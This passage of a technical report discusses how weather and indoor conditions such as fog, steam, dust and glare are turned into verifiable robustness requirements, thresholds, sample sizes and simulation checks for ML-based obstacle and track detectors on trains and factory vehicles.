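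Experience on real lines cannot yet fill these gaps. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes 49 GoA4 runs on a Dutch line with a speed limit of 125 km/h. The train used stereo cameras and lidar to detect signals and obstacles, and staff in a control centre could drive it remotely if the conditions for GoA4 no longer held. The runs took place between June and September 2025, so they probably included little dense fog. Forty-nine runs are also too few to demonstrate a failure rate anywhere near the explicit limits in any weather.

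### Fog-like conditions inside a factory

A factory roof keeps out most weather, but some indoor conditions affect sensors in the same way. Steam from a washing station contains water droplets, like fog, and can be much denser. At a visibility of 2 metres, the example detector would detect objects only up to about 1.1 metres ahead, less than the 1.9 metres the factory vehicle needs. A lidar might register the edge of the steam cloud as a solid object and stop the vehicle. This is safe, but if the steam is there all day, the vehicle won't be able to get through.

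Dust is a slower problem. Airborne dust scatters light, and dust that settles on a lens or lidar window stays there until someone cleans it. A component can therefore lose performance gradually over several weeks even if conditions in the hall don't change. Visibility sensors on the wall would not detect this, so the developer needs a check on the vehicle.

Polished or wet floors can reflect lamps into a camera and produce mirror images of people and shelves. They can also reflect a laser pulse away from the lidar, which then receives no echo from the floor, or receives one by an indirect path and places an object where there is none. Ballast and sleepers cause a train little trouble of this kind, so a robustness test designed for the train could easily miss the problem.

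The largest changes in light for a factory vehicle probably occur at loading doors. A hall might have 300 lux, while direct sunlight outside reaches 100,000. When a door opens, part of the camera image becomes completely white until the exposure adjusts, and a person standing in the doorway may disappear against the background. If the adjustment takes half a second, a vehicle at 1.5 m/s travels 75 centimetres, while a train leaving a tunnel at 120 km/h travels 17 metres. Human eyes also need time to adjust, and Milius and colleagues list tunnel lighting among the main causes of temporary glare for drivers. The train travels further while its camera adjusts, but the factory vehicle may have less room, because people in a hall often work within two or three metres of its path.

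Because of these conditions, developers of the factory vehicle still need to test its robustness to low contrast, dirt, reflections and rapid changes of brightness, though they can probably leave out natural fog and falling rain. Two industrial standards help with part of this. Under ASTM F3218, testers of automatic industrial vehicles record environmental conditions such as lighting, temperature, humidity and the floor surface. This makes results from different halls comparable, but the standard does not specify which conditions a vehicle must withstand. ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, does not cover the additional hazards of severe conditions such as extreme climates and cold stores, so a manufacturer that wants to use a truck in a freezer or in winter weather has to analyse those hazards separately.

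### When the vehicle goes outside

Many factories have several buildings, and vehicles carry parts between them. At BMW's plant in Dingolfing, Germany, new cars drive themselves from assembly to the finishing area along a route that is partly outdoors. Lidar sensors installed beside the route monitor the surroundings. The ODD for such a site should include rain, low sun and fog unless the operator stops the vehicles in bad weather.

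Even outdoors, fog is a less serious problem for a factory vehicle than for the regional train. A tractor that pulls trailers across a yard at 25 km/h, brakes at 2 m/s² on a wet surface and reacts within half a second needs about 16 metres to stop. The example detector could cover that distance at a visibility of 30 metres, which is extremely dense fog. Ice would be a much greater concern, because the tractor would need about 52 metres if its deceleration fell to 0.5 m/s². The owner of the yard can also place more sensors along the route, so that each has to cover only a short distance, or lower the speed limit without having to recalculate a regional timetable.

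The following cases use the values given above. They also include the regional train approaching another train at 5 km/h to couple to it.

| Vehicle and place | Stopping distance (m) | What fog means for obstacle detection |
|---|---|---|
| Regional train, open line, 120 km/h | 728 | A severe limit, as people can reach the track |
| Metro train behind barriers, 80 km/h | About 330 | Little effect, as the barriers keep people out |
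| Regional train, coupling, 5 km/h | 2.6 | Little effect unless visibility is only a few metres |
| Yard tractor, 25 km/h | 16 | A limit only in extremely dense fog |
| Factory vehicle, indoors, 5.4 km/h | 1.9 | No natural fog, but dense steam can have the same effect |

Fog matters a lot for the regional train on the open line but little while it is coupling, because its speed and task are different. While coupling, the train has more in common with the factory vehicle than with a train on the open line. The label "train" or "factory" therefore isn't specific enough to determine which conditions a component must withstand. The ODD has to specify the speed, the surroundings and who can enter them.

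The illustrative ODD for the factory vehicle requires it to stay at least 10 metres from an open loading door, which keeps it out of most of the glare, drifting fog and rainwater near the entrance. If the plant manager later removes this rule so that the vehicle can unload lorries, the developer has to add weather to the robustness requirements and test the component again, even though the building and the vehicle have not changed.

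## How does a weather condition become a requirement that a test can pass or fail?

An ODD entry such as "visibility of 200 metres or more" specifies the conditions in which a component has to work but not how well, so a component cannot pass or fail a test against it. A testable requirement also needs a performance measure, a set of test data and a threshold, which is the lowest acceptable score. Developers have workable methods for choosing the measure and the data, but their methods for choosing the threshold are much weaker.

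### Performance and robustness in one requirement

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a six-stage process for building the safety case of a learned component. It begins with a safety requirement that doesn't depend on the technology inside the component. In their road example, when a car is 50 metres from a pedestrian crossing, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. Engineers then translate this into requirements on the model's output, which must always include two kinds:

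- *Performance requirements*, such as locating a feature to within 5 pixels, or identifying the presence of any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
- *Robustness requirements*, such as performing as required across a defined range of lighting, or identifying a person whatever their pose.

It is unclear how the two kinds of requirement combine. Suppose 90% of the test images show daytime and 10% show night, and a detector has an accuracy of 0.96 by day and 0.66 at night. Its overall accuracy is 0.93, so the developer can reasonably claim that it meets the performance requirement, but an assessor can just as reasonably object that it doesn't perform as required at night. The wording leaves unclear whether the required 0.93 applies to the average or to each lighting condition.

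Accuracy is also a poor measure for this task, because a detector that never reports anyone can pass an accuracy test if the defined area is nearly always empty. For much the same reason, Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, and they note that developers may have to trade missed detections against false alarms.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) argues that performance and robustness belong in the same requirement. Hawkins is a co-author, so the paper refines AMLAS more than it challenges it. It keeps the sentence about the crossing and adds that the requirement must hold "under all conditions defined in" a listed set. One set might contain only situations with an undamaged camera, and another might include a scratched lens. Together, the sets should cover every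 condition in which the component is meant to work.

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive these sets from a grid of camera faults and have not yet tested the approach on a real system. Their wording is useful even without the grid, because it requires testers to state the conditions with any score they report. But the sentence about the crossing still needs a threshold for how many pedestrians the detector may miss.

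### From a safety concern to a verifiable requirement

Schnitzer and colleagues call their method the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. An AI safety concern is an AI-specific underlying issue that may harm the safety of a system, such as lack of robustness or inaccurate labels in the training data. The method supports a safety case by showing that each relevant concern is under control. For the train's track detector, it has four steps:

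1. A team of AI specialists, railway experts and safety engineers chooses the concerns that apply. It starts from published lists, drops irrelevant entries (such as problems with synthetic data, if the project uses none) and adds any that the lists lack.
2. The team breaks each concern down into goals that are specific enough to measure.
3. For each goal, the team writes one or more verifiable requirements, which the evidence must show to be either met or not met.
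4. Developers apply the metrics. If the component misses a requirement, they take a corrective measure, such as retraining, and measure again until it passes.

Some verifiable requirements don't involve a measurement. To address poor choices in the model's design, a project can require at least *n* independent experts to review and approve the reasons for each choice. To address inaccurate labels, it can require the people who mark the track in the images to pass a test on the labelling guidelines. Without clear guidelines, one person may mark only the metal rails and another the whole track structure.

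Fog makes labelling harder. One person may stop marking where the rails fade from view, while another continues along the known course of the line. A detector that stops where the rails fade would score better against the first person's labels than the second's. The guidelines therefore need a rule for track that the camera can't see, or the fog score will partly depend on who labelled the images.

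Schnitzer and colleagues break lack of robustness into three goals for the track detector:

| Goal | Verifiable requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness against deliberate attacks is not relevant to this use | A written argument exists, and a team with safety, AI and railway expertise has approved it |
| The detector is robust under the adverse conditions in the ODD | Its score reaches the threshold for every condition |
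| A search has revealed no unknown weaknesses | Its score on the examples from that search reaches a threshold |

The third goal is needed because nobody can be sure that the list of conditions is complete. Its weakness is that the result depends on how hard the team searches. A team that tries ten unusual variations of the track images may well find nothing, but would probably find something if it tried 10,000, so the requirement should also specify how much effort to put into the search. If the team discovers that wet leaves on the rails cause detection errors, it should add them to the listed conditions with their own threshold.

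Schnitzer and colleagues write the requirement for the second goal as

PI(D_i) ≥ v_i for every condition i in the ODD

D_i is a data set that represents condition i, PI is the performance indicator, and v_i is the threshold for condition i. For the track detector, PI is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). The words "for every condition" remove the ambiguity in the AMLAS example, because a good daytime score can no longer make up for a bad score at night.

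### A worked example with four conditions

The scores, thresholds and shares of running time in this example are invented.

| Condition | Share of running time | mIoU | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 60% | 0.91 | 0.85 | Pass |
| Rain by day, up to 50 mm/h | 10% | 0.86 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Fog by day, visibility 200 to 1,000 m | 2% | 0.71 | 0.75 | Fail |
| Clear night | 28% | 0.79 | 0.75 | Pass |

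The detector fails because it misses one of the four thresholds. If the only requirement were an average score of at least 0.85, weighted by running time, the detector would pass with 0.87. Even if it scored zero in fog, its average would be 0.853 and it would still pass.

The developers can retrain the network on foggy images, fit a better camera, or remove fog from the ODD. Removing fog eliminates the third row, and the unchanged network meets every remaining requirement. This is legitimate as long as the train stays out of fog. The requirement moves from the network to the railway, which must now measure visibility and enforce the limit. For the factory vehicle, removing fog has almost no drawback.

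A less drastic option is to raise the ODD's minimum visibility. Suppose half the images in the fog data set have visibility from 200 to 500 metres, where the detector scores 0.62, and half have visibility from 500 to 1,000 metres, where it scores 0.80. If the developers raise the minimum to 500 metres, the detector passes and the train can still run in light fog.

The result also depends on the mix of test images. If 80% of the images in the original fog data set had come from the lighter fog, the overall fog score would have been 0.764 and the detector would have passed without any change to the network or the ODD. The strictness of the rule therefore depends on how the conditions are divided, and a wide band needs either a fixed mix of images or separate thresholds for its parts. The table also has no row for fog at night, although the train's ODD permits it, and good scores in fog and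 at night separately don't show that the detector can handle both at once.

### Who sets the threshold?

Schnitzer and colleagues assign the choice of thresholds to the same mixed team of experts. They ask the team to weigh likelihood and severity but give no formula for combining the two and no values for the track detector. They list the choice of thresholds as a subject for further research.

The likelihood of a condition can at least be used to calculate a requirement, starting from safe.trAIn's limit of 1% for failures on demand. Assume that obstacles are equally common in all four conditions, and that the system misses 0.5% of them on clear days, 1% in rain and 1.5% at night. Weighted by running time, these misses use up 0.3, 0.1 and 0.42 percentage points of the limit, which leaves 0.18 points for fog. Fog accounts for 2% of running time, so the system may miss 0.18 / 2, or 9%, of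 obstacles in fog.

On a line with fog for 4% of running time and correspondingly fewer clear days, the limit falls to just under 5%. A system good enough for one line may therefore not be good enough for another with the same ODD.

On a line with fog for only 0.1% of running time, the system could miss every obstacle in fog and still stay within the 1%. The calculation then gives no requirement for fog, which can't be right for passengers who travel in it. Accounting for severity does little to correct this if a collision with a person counts as fatal at any speed, as in the German standard that Tagiew cites, because severity then differs little between conditions. The team would do better to set a minimum for each condition, however rare, and use likelihood only to make the requirement stricter.

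The threshold also depends on the train's other components. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a redundant component without machine learning can lower the performance required of the learned one. If a radar covers the same stretch of track in fog, the camera network may have a lower threshold to meet than on a train without radar, so a manufacturer can't simply copy a threshold from another project.

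The team has to set the threshold before the test, as Schnitzer and colleagues specify. A team that sees a score of 0.71 and then lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 turns a failure into a pass without making the train any safer. A team can have good reasons for revising a threshold, such as a lower speed limit in fog, but it should record them in the safety case.

### Why a component score is not a safety figure

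The 9% limit applies to missed obstacles, but the track detector's score measures how much areas in an image overlap, and no general formula converts one into the other. Hawkins and colleagues say more generally that developers can't measure risk directly on a model, so they have to translate safety into properties they can measure. Errors of the same kind can also differ greatly in their effects. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph slows a car down, but misreading it as 70 mph could kill someone.

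This problem is particularly awkward for the track detector because distant track takes up so little of the image. On straight, level track, the track's width in the image and its distance below the horizon are both inversely proportional to distance, so the area of all the track beyond a distance d is proportional to 1/d². If the nearest visible track is 10 metres ahead, the part beyond 100 metres makes up (10/100)², or 1%, of the track pixels. A mask that is perfect up to 100 metres and blank beyond that therefore scores 0.99.

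If the system uses the mask to decide whether a person is on the track or beside it, this nearly perfect mask is no help beyond 100 metres. A train at 120 km/h needs about 730 metres to stop. Another mask might have slightly ragged edges along its whole length and score only 0.90, but still allow the right decision at every distance. Raising the threshold would reject this second, more useful mask before the first.

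A better requirement would specify a distance. For a train that may travel at up to 40 km/h in fog and needs 88 metres to stop from that speed, it might read: "At a visibility of 200 to 1,000 metres, the detector shall mark the track correctly up to at least 100 metres ahead in 99% of images." The 99% is again invented, and "correctly" needs a tolerance in centimetres. But a railway engineer can at least see how the distance relates to braking, which is impossible with an mIoU of 0.75.

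Simulation can help with the remaining figures. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking requirements by simulating a system that meets them. For the train, developers could take correct masks, damage them in different ways until they only just meet the requirement, and pass them to the rest of the simulated system. If the simulated train then hits people, the requirement is too weak.

EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a position note from the French rail safety authority, gives a simplified example of why the rest of the system matters. A detector classifies what is ahead of the train as no obstacle, a person, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train brakes for people, animals, trees and rocks, so mistaking a person for a rock doesn't change what the train does. It accelerates to the maximum permitted speed for smoke, because stopping beside a fire could set the train alight.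 The safety case therefore depends on the reliability of the outputs "no obstacle" and "smoke", rather than on overall accuracy.

EPSF does not discuss fog in this example, but a bank of fog can look a lot like smoke. If the detector confuses the two, the train will speed up just as its view ahead gets shorter. The developer would need a separate threshold for false smoke reports in fog, which a general robustness score would not provide.

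Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge the gap between component and system, and state that their method doesn't estimate a system's probability of causing harm. They also warn that definitive thresholds can create false confidence, and want the experts to discuss and document whether the evidence is adequate. This makes a pass-or-fail requirement somewhat less appealing, because people must still judge whether the threshold was right, even though the test result is objective.

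### What safe.trAIn could not show

The safe.trAIn project applied the method to obstacle detection with a list of 22 concerns. Zeller and Schnitzer report suitable methods or documentary evidence for 17 of them, including lack of robustness. They consider another, concept drift, irrelevant because the obstacles, such as people, will not change significantly during a train's lifetime. The project could not demonstrate that it had mitigated the other four:

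| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Problems with synthetic data | Sufficient evidence that the gap between synthetic and real data is harmless, which Zeller and Schnitzer also could not find in any publication |
| Unreliability in corner cases | A way to identify the corner cases of an ODD and show good performance in them, and reliable detection of situations unlike the training data |
| Uncertainty | The project did not address this concern |
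| Data drift | Methods exist for noticing changes in service, but the project had not applied them |

These gaps also affect the robustness result. Real images of every adverse condition are scarce, so Schnitzer and colleagues propose creating the data sets D_i by altering real images, for example by changing brightness and contrast. A pass in artificial fog is evidence about real fog only if the artificial fog is realistic enough, and whether such data is realistic enough is the first of the four concerns the project couldn't resolve. It is therefore too optimistic to call robustness manageable for any condition without enough real images.

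Corner cases matter for a similar reason. The train's ODD permits heavy rain and very low light at the same time, and a detector can meet the threshold for each condition alone but fail when they occur together. Zeller and Schnitzer do not publish scores or thresholds for the obstacle detector, so the project's main contribution to robustness is a method for organising the evidence. Whether a detector can meet suitable thresholds in fog is still unknown.

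Zeller and Schnitzer cite a case study that applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians. Even with a very restricted ODD, the safety argument became huge, and it was unclear whether the argument was complete.

### What the law and the authorities require

Schnitzer and colleagues quote the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, which tied the "appropriate" level of robustness to the system's intended purpose. The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, omits that link, but the explanatory *Recital 74*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still calls for a level appropriate to the intended purpose. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states in its documents.

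This gives the ODD some legal weight. A provider that clearly excludes fog from the stated conditions of use can argue that poor performance in fog is compatible with an appropriate level of robustness. However, Article 15 also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their environment. That requirement has no obvious limit, so it is much harder to convert into a threshold.

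*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates do not depend on the standards being finished.

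Neither the train nor the factory vehicle has to comply with Article 15 directly. For trains, the European Commission's *Article 106* obliges the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts technical rules for AI safety components on railways, but sets no deadline. The 2026 regulation makes a similar arrangement for machinery, including driverless factory vehicles. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In both cases, the required robustness will depend on the sector's rules.

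Existing standards do not supply the thresholds either. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, describes how to develop an assurance argument but does not specify the AI safety requirements a system must meet. The main railway safety standard, EN 50126, does not yet address machine learning. EN 50716, a newer standard on railway software, describes the challenges of machine learning only in general terms in an annex.

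EPSF's conditions are closer to a verifiable requirement. The authority wants manufacturers to demonstrate an accuracy level for each output of a learned component within a stated scope of use. That scope must include the maximum speed and the limits for daylight and weather, such as snow and fog. The safety case must guarantee that nobody uses the system outside that scope. An output counts as accurate only if it also arrives in time, which a score on stored images doesn't measure.

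EPSF also wants manufacturers to monitor accuracy in service, since sensors age and the surroundings change. After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did, and they need the skills and tools to examine its output critically. EPSF authorises the whole vehicle or installation and there is no separate approval for the component, so even a network that passes every weather test depends on the safety case for the whole train.

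In the note, EPSF says it has no expertise in machine learning and presents these conditions as initial thoughts. French rail rules contained no requirements on the subject at the time. The note doesn't set an accuracy level for fog or any other condition. EU rules give target failure rates for technical functions, but EPSF notes that a less strict target is acceptable if the applicant shows that it maintains the existing level of safety. The manufacturer has to derive the accuracy level from the target for the whole train, and EPSF leaves open how many tests are needed to demonstrate that level.

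## Which tests are needed, how many, and may the weather be simulated?

A tester can choose cases so that every combination of conditions occurs at least once, or draw them at random in the proportions expected in service. Covering every combination is a good way to find failures, but only a sample in realistic proportions shows how often failures will happen. Either way, a railway needs far more foggy encounters with obstacles than it can record, so testers must decide how far to trust artificial weather.

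### Covering the combinations

Shahbeigi and colleagues build their grid from faults that can degrade a vehicle's camera. They start from a published list of thirty factors, exclude those that change neither the brightness nor the position of pixels, and give each of the others two or three states. A lens scratch, for instance, can be insignificant, tolerable for the AI or bad enough to impair detection. They then combine the states within five groups:

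| Group | Examples | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras as built | Misaligned sensor, impure lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, vibration of the mount | 36 |
| Use | Scratches, obstructions, a displaced sensor | 108 |
| Environment | Saturated sensor, extreme temperature, low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Windscreen distortion, unstable power supply | 24 |

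Testing each group separately takes 252 cases. Testing every combination across the groups takes 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 80.6 million cases, which would last more than two and a half years at one test per second. But separate tests can miss harmful combinations. For example, scratches and low light are in different groups, so the 252 cases may not include a scratched lens in darkness, even though a scratch does the most harm when it scatters lamplight at night.

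Leaving out impossible combinations helps only a little. The factors in the "use" group have 144 combinations, and excluding those in which an impact leaves the sensor in place gives the published figure of 108. The grid's list of dependencies also links scratches to obstructions and changed vehicle settings to a displaced sensor. Applying these links as strictly would leave only 70 combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the problem of scale, and the choice of the most critical combinations, to future work.

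The environment group includes low light but not fog or rain in the air, which is understandable in a list of camera faults, but tests for a train have to include both. Adding three levels of fog and four of rain multiplies the number of combinations in the crossed grid by twelve, to about 970 million. The tester also has to add back faults that only delay or drop images, which Shahbeigi and colleagues exclude because they don't alter the picture. These faults matter because a train at 120 km/h travels 33 metres during one second without images.

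A common compromise is to cover every pair of states instead of every full combination. A few dozen cases are enough for the grid's 22 factors. At least one will combine a scratched lens with darkness, but there may be none that also includes rain.

A covering set can't show how often a component will fail, because it gives rare conditions about as many cases as common ones. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) tested an object detector on images that covered every pair, triple or quadruple of features in a simple scheme. The more combinations they covered, the less the test set resembled the original data. They conclude that such sets will never reproduce the quality figures a developer reports.

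They also tested a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, for which the developer's accuracy was about 0.955. Selecting test cases uniformly gave a clearly different figure. Selecting them according to the estimated frequency of each attribute gave a much closer one, and including dependencies between attributes brought it closer still. However, all of these test sets came from the network's training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the developer's figure is right, only that a realistic mix of cases reproduces it.

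### Sampling in realistic proportions

To choose cases for a train in realistic proportions, the tester needs to know how common each kind of weather, track and traffic is. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, adds this information to a structured description of the ODD, in the form of probabilities. His weather model works like this:

1. The tester divides each condition into classes. The conditions are rainfall, visibility, wind and the position of the sun, together with the season, time of day and temperature, which influence them.
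2. The tester looks up how often each class occurs on its own. Each season gets a probability of 0.25, for example, and wind speeds in Germany follow a known statistical curve.
3. The tester adds rules about how the conditions depend on each other. It doesn't snow when it is warm, and the temperature rises towards midday. A noise setting loosens a rule, so that fog can still occur now and then under a high sun.
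4. An algorithm calculates a probability for every combination. It keeps the frequencies from step 2 and follows the rules as closely as they allow.
5. A program draws combinations with these probabilities and picks exact values, such as 87 km/h from a class of 50 to 150 km/h.

This way, nobody has to estimate each combination by hand. Seven conditions with four classes each already have 16,384 combinations. The rules matter because fog is more common in the morning and evening, when the sun is low. If the program drew visibility and time of day independently, too many foggy test cases would be at midday.

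If one class covers visibility from 200 to 1,000 metres and the program picks exact values evenly within it, half the foggy cases will have visibility above 600 metres. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing a class until a failure is about equally likely everywhere in it. By that rule this fog class is too wide, because the earlier example detector finds a person at 107 metres at one end of it and at 537 metres at the other.

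Wiesbrock's railway example is also preliminary. It contains a train, cars, signals, stations and woods, but no pedestrians, and its weather figures are averages for Germany. A railway would have to add people on the track and the weather records of its own line. Wiesbrock says the next step is a thorough trial on a real AI system.

The method can also be applied to tests a team has already run. Suppose a team tested 1,000 cases in each of the four conditions used earlier and found the same failure rates as before, from 0.5% on clear days to 9% in fog. The plain average is 3%, but the average weighted by running time is 1%. The team also has to recalculate the uncertainty, because clear days have 60% of the weight but supplied only a quarter of the cases. Weighting can't make up for a condition the team never tested.

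### How many cases are enough?

Wiesbrock treats each test case as a trial that the system passes or fails, and uses a standard formula for the number of cases:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the developer expects. The tester accepts a risk α of failing a system that is as good as expected, and a risk β of passing one whose failure rate is p₀. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for a risk of 5% and 1.282 for a risk of 10%.

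Suppose a developer expects a failure rate of 0.5% and wants to show that it is below 1%, with α at 5% and β at 10%. The formula gives

n ≥ (1.645 × 0.0705 + 1.282 × 0.0995)² / 0.005² ≈ 2,400

In 2,400 cases, a system with a failure rate of 0.5% will fail about 12 times on average, and one with a rate of 1% about 24 times. The pass mark is in between, at 17 failures. Other limits give very different numbers:

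| Highest acceptable rate | Expected rate | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 460 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2,400 |
| 1% | 0.89% | 66,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 24,000 |

A limit ten times as strict needs ten times as many cases, but a small gap between the expected rate and the limit raises the number even more. The split between the two risks has less effect. Passing a bad system is more dangerous than failing a good one, so a safety case should probably allow a 5% risk of the first error and 10% of the second, which raises the number of cases from 2,400 to about 2,600.

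A smaller test uses only 300 cases. If a system handles all of them without failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. But a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass this test only 22% of the time. Most of the additional 2,100 cases in the larger test therefore serve to reduce the chance that a good system fails the test through bad luck.

The pass mark also needs checking. To test a claimed failure rate of 5%, plus or minus half a percentage point, Wiesbrock and Großmann require 9,326 cases and allow 513 failures. That is 5.5% of the cases, so a system with a true failure rate of 5.5% would pass about half the time.

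All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent. A camera that takes ten images a second collects 2,400 images in four minutes, but if they all show the same person on the same stretch of track, they amount to little more than one case. For obstacle detection, a tester should count encounters rather than images.

Random sampling becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very small. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for missed obstacles on a driverless freight train. Showing with 95% confidence that the train meets this limit by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a miss, or about 3,400 years for one train running non-stop. The paper proposes using several independent detectors instead, so that the system misses an obstacle only if more than one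 fails at the same time.

### Fog needs its own sample

Suppose that fog is present for 2% of a train's operation and that a detector fails in 20% of cases in fog and 0.5% of all others. Its total failure rate is

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.89%

The overall miss rate of 0.89% meets a limit of 1%, although the detector misses one person in five in fog. A test with 2,400 cases would probably reject the detector because its overall miss rate is so close to the limit. With 66,000 cases, the developer would have a good chance of showing that it passes. More testing doesn't reveal the high miss rate in fog if the developer reports only the total.

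The same average can also make redundant detectors look safer than they are. If two such detectors failed independently, both would miss the same obstacle in 0.89% × 0.89%, or about 0.008%, of cases. But fog affects both at once. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the obstacle in 4% of foggy cases, which raises the overall rate to about 0.08%, ten times the first figure. Gleirscher and colleagues require a statistical test of independence between detectors, which has to include enough fog to reveal this effect.

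The remedy is to sample and test within each condition. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that misses light-skinned people in one case in ten billion and dark-skinned people in two cases in a hundred million. It can meet an average limit of one in a hundred million while treating dark-skinned people much worse. He therefore restricts the probability model to one group at a time and applies the formula within that group. For fog, the tester draws only foggy cases, with the time of day, temperature and other conditions in the proportions found in fog.

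To show a failure rate below 1% in fog, the tester then needs 2,400 foggy cases. A random sample of all operation would need 120,000 cases to include that many. If the team can justify a limit of 5% in fog, 460 foggy cases are enough. The advantage of the stricter limit is that a system that meets it in every condition also has an overall failure rate below 1%, however much fog a line gets in a given year.

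Separate tests create a smaller problem, which is that a good system is more likely to fail at least one by bad luck. If the risk is 5% on each of eight tests, the risk of failing at least one is 34%. The team shouldn't just repeat the failed test, because a second attempt nearly doubles the chance that a bad system passes. It can instead plan about 3,700 cases per condition from the start, which brings a good system's total risk of failing back to about 5%.

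### Three ways to make weather

A railway can stage encounters by placing dummies on a closed track, but it has to wait for fog. If each approach takes ten minutes, 2,400 approaches take 400 hours. If fog is present for 2% of the year, there are about 175 foggy hours annually, so the tests would take more than two years even if they used every foggy hour, day and night. Recording real people is harder still. *OSDaR-AR* (2026) notes that, for safety reasons, an existing data set with pedestrians on the track often had to rely on recordings from a stationary or reversing train.

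Altering real images is the cheapest substitute for real weather. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) uses a network to estimate the distance to every point in a clear image. It then converts the chosen visibility into an extinction coefficient and applies Koschmieder's law, so that distant objects fade more than near ones. It uses the same coefficient to weaken the lidar signal, which keeps the camera and lidar data consistent.

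The altered images keep their original labels, which is convenient but can distort test results. At a visibility of 50 metres, a car 150 metres away retains about 0.01% of its contrast. It is invisible in the image but still counts as a missed detection. A tester has to either remove such labels or keep them deliberately because the train needs to detect the car anyway.

Computer graphics let the tester control the whole scene, including the exact moment a person steps onto the track, but the scenery, people and light are then artificial as well as the fog. *FogDrive*, for example, renders fog at three calibrated densities, but it has no pedestrian labels yet and its fog does not affect the radar signal. *OSDaR-AR* reports that railway simulators have not been able to fully replace real data, and favours augmented reality, which places virtual objects in real recordings.

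Rain machines and fog chambers use real water and real sensors, so they avoid many errors of simulation. Their settings can still be misleading. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from two European test sites:

| Site | Rainfall set (mm/h) | Rainfall measured (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
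| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

The example ODD for the train allows up to 50 mm/h of rain. If a team sets the CARISSMA machine to 50 mm/h, it tests its sensors in only 31 mm/h, so a pass doesn't cover rain between 31 and 50 mm/h.

Artificial rain is also uneven. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres, and their two preferred sensor paths through that area had average intensities of 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h. Drop size also affects sensor readings. In one experiment they cite, a lidar received fewer echoes from its target as the rain increased, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm/h, apparently because the rain machine used different nozzles at that setting. Xia and colleagues therefore measure the size and speed of the drops along the path, compare them with about 10,000 samples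 of real rain, and report an equivalent intensity with an uncertainty.

A fog chamber's length limits the detection distances it can test. Mohamed and Huang mention a chamber 30 metres long, which is more than enough for the factory vehicle, but the train has to detect people at about 100 metres in fog. Denser fog could partly compensate, because contrast depends on the ratio of distance to visibility. A target 30 metres away in 60-metre visibility keeps 22% of its contrast, the same as a target 100 metres away in 200-metre visibility. The target in the chamber would also have to be a dummy about 54 centimetres tall to look the same size as an adult at 100 metres. Testers should compare such a scale model with real fog before treating it as equivalent.

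### Two checks for the reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between simulated and real data that can make test results misleading. For the train's track detector, Schnitzer and colleagues propose two checks. The first compares performance:

|PI(D_real) − PI(D_synth)| ≤ ε

PI is again the mean intersection over union, D_real and D_synth are sets of real and synthetic images, and ε is a tolerance that experts set in advance. Apart from the fog, the images have to be similar in respects such as the objects on the track, because otherwise those objects might cause a difference in score.

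This check needs real foggy images, which the team lacks, and a small number gives only a very rough answer. If a detector misses 5 of 100 obstacles in real fog, its true failure rate could be from about 2% to 11%, so the comparison could easily overlook a serious gap. The averages can also be equal when the detector makes different mistakes, such as losing distant track in real fog and nearby track in artificial fog. The check also rejects artificial fog that is harder than real fog, although a pass in harder fog would be good evidence for safety.

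Schnitzer and colleagues consider comparing scores insufficient, partly because the result depends so much on the chosen images. Their other check uses the network's activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce when it processes an image. The team records the activations in selected layers for both sets of images and measures how far the two distributions differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the network is processing the synthetic images differently and the team shouldn't rely on them.

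Comparing activations could reveal a problem that the scores miss, but the result is harder to interpret. A different camera might change the activations without affecting the detector's decisions, and a small difference in one layer might matter a lot. Schnitzer and colleagues give no values for the tolerance in either check. The checks are best used to reject bad synthetic data, since passing both doesn't prove the data are good enough.

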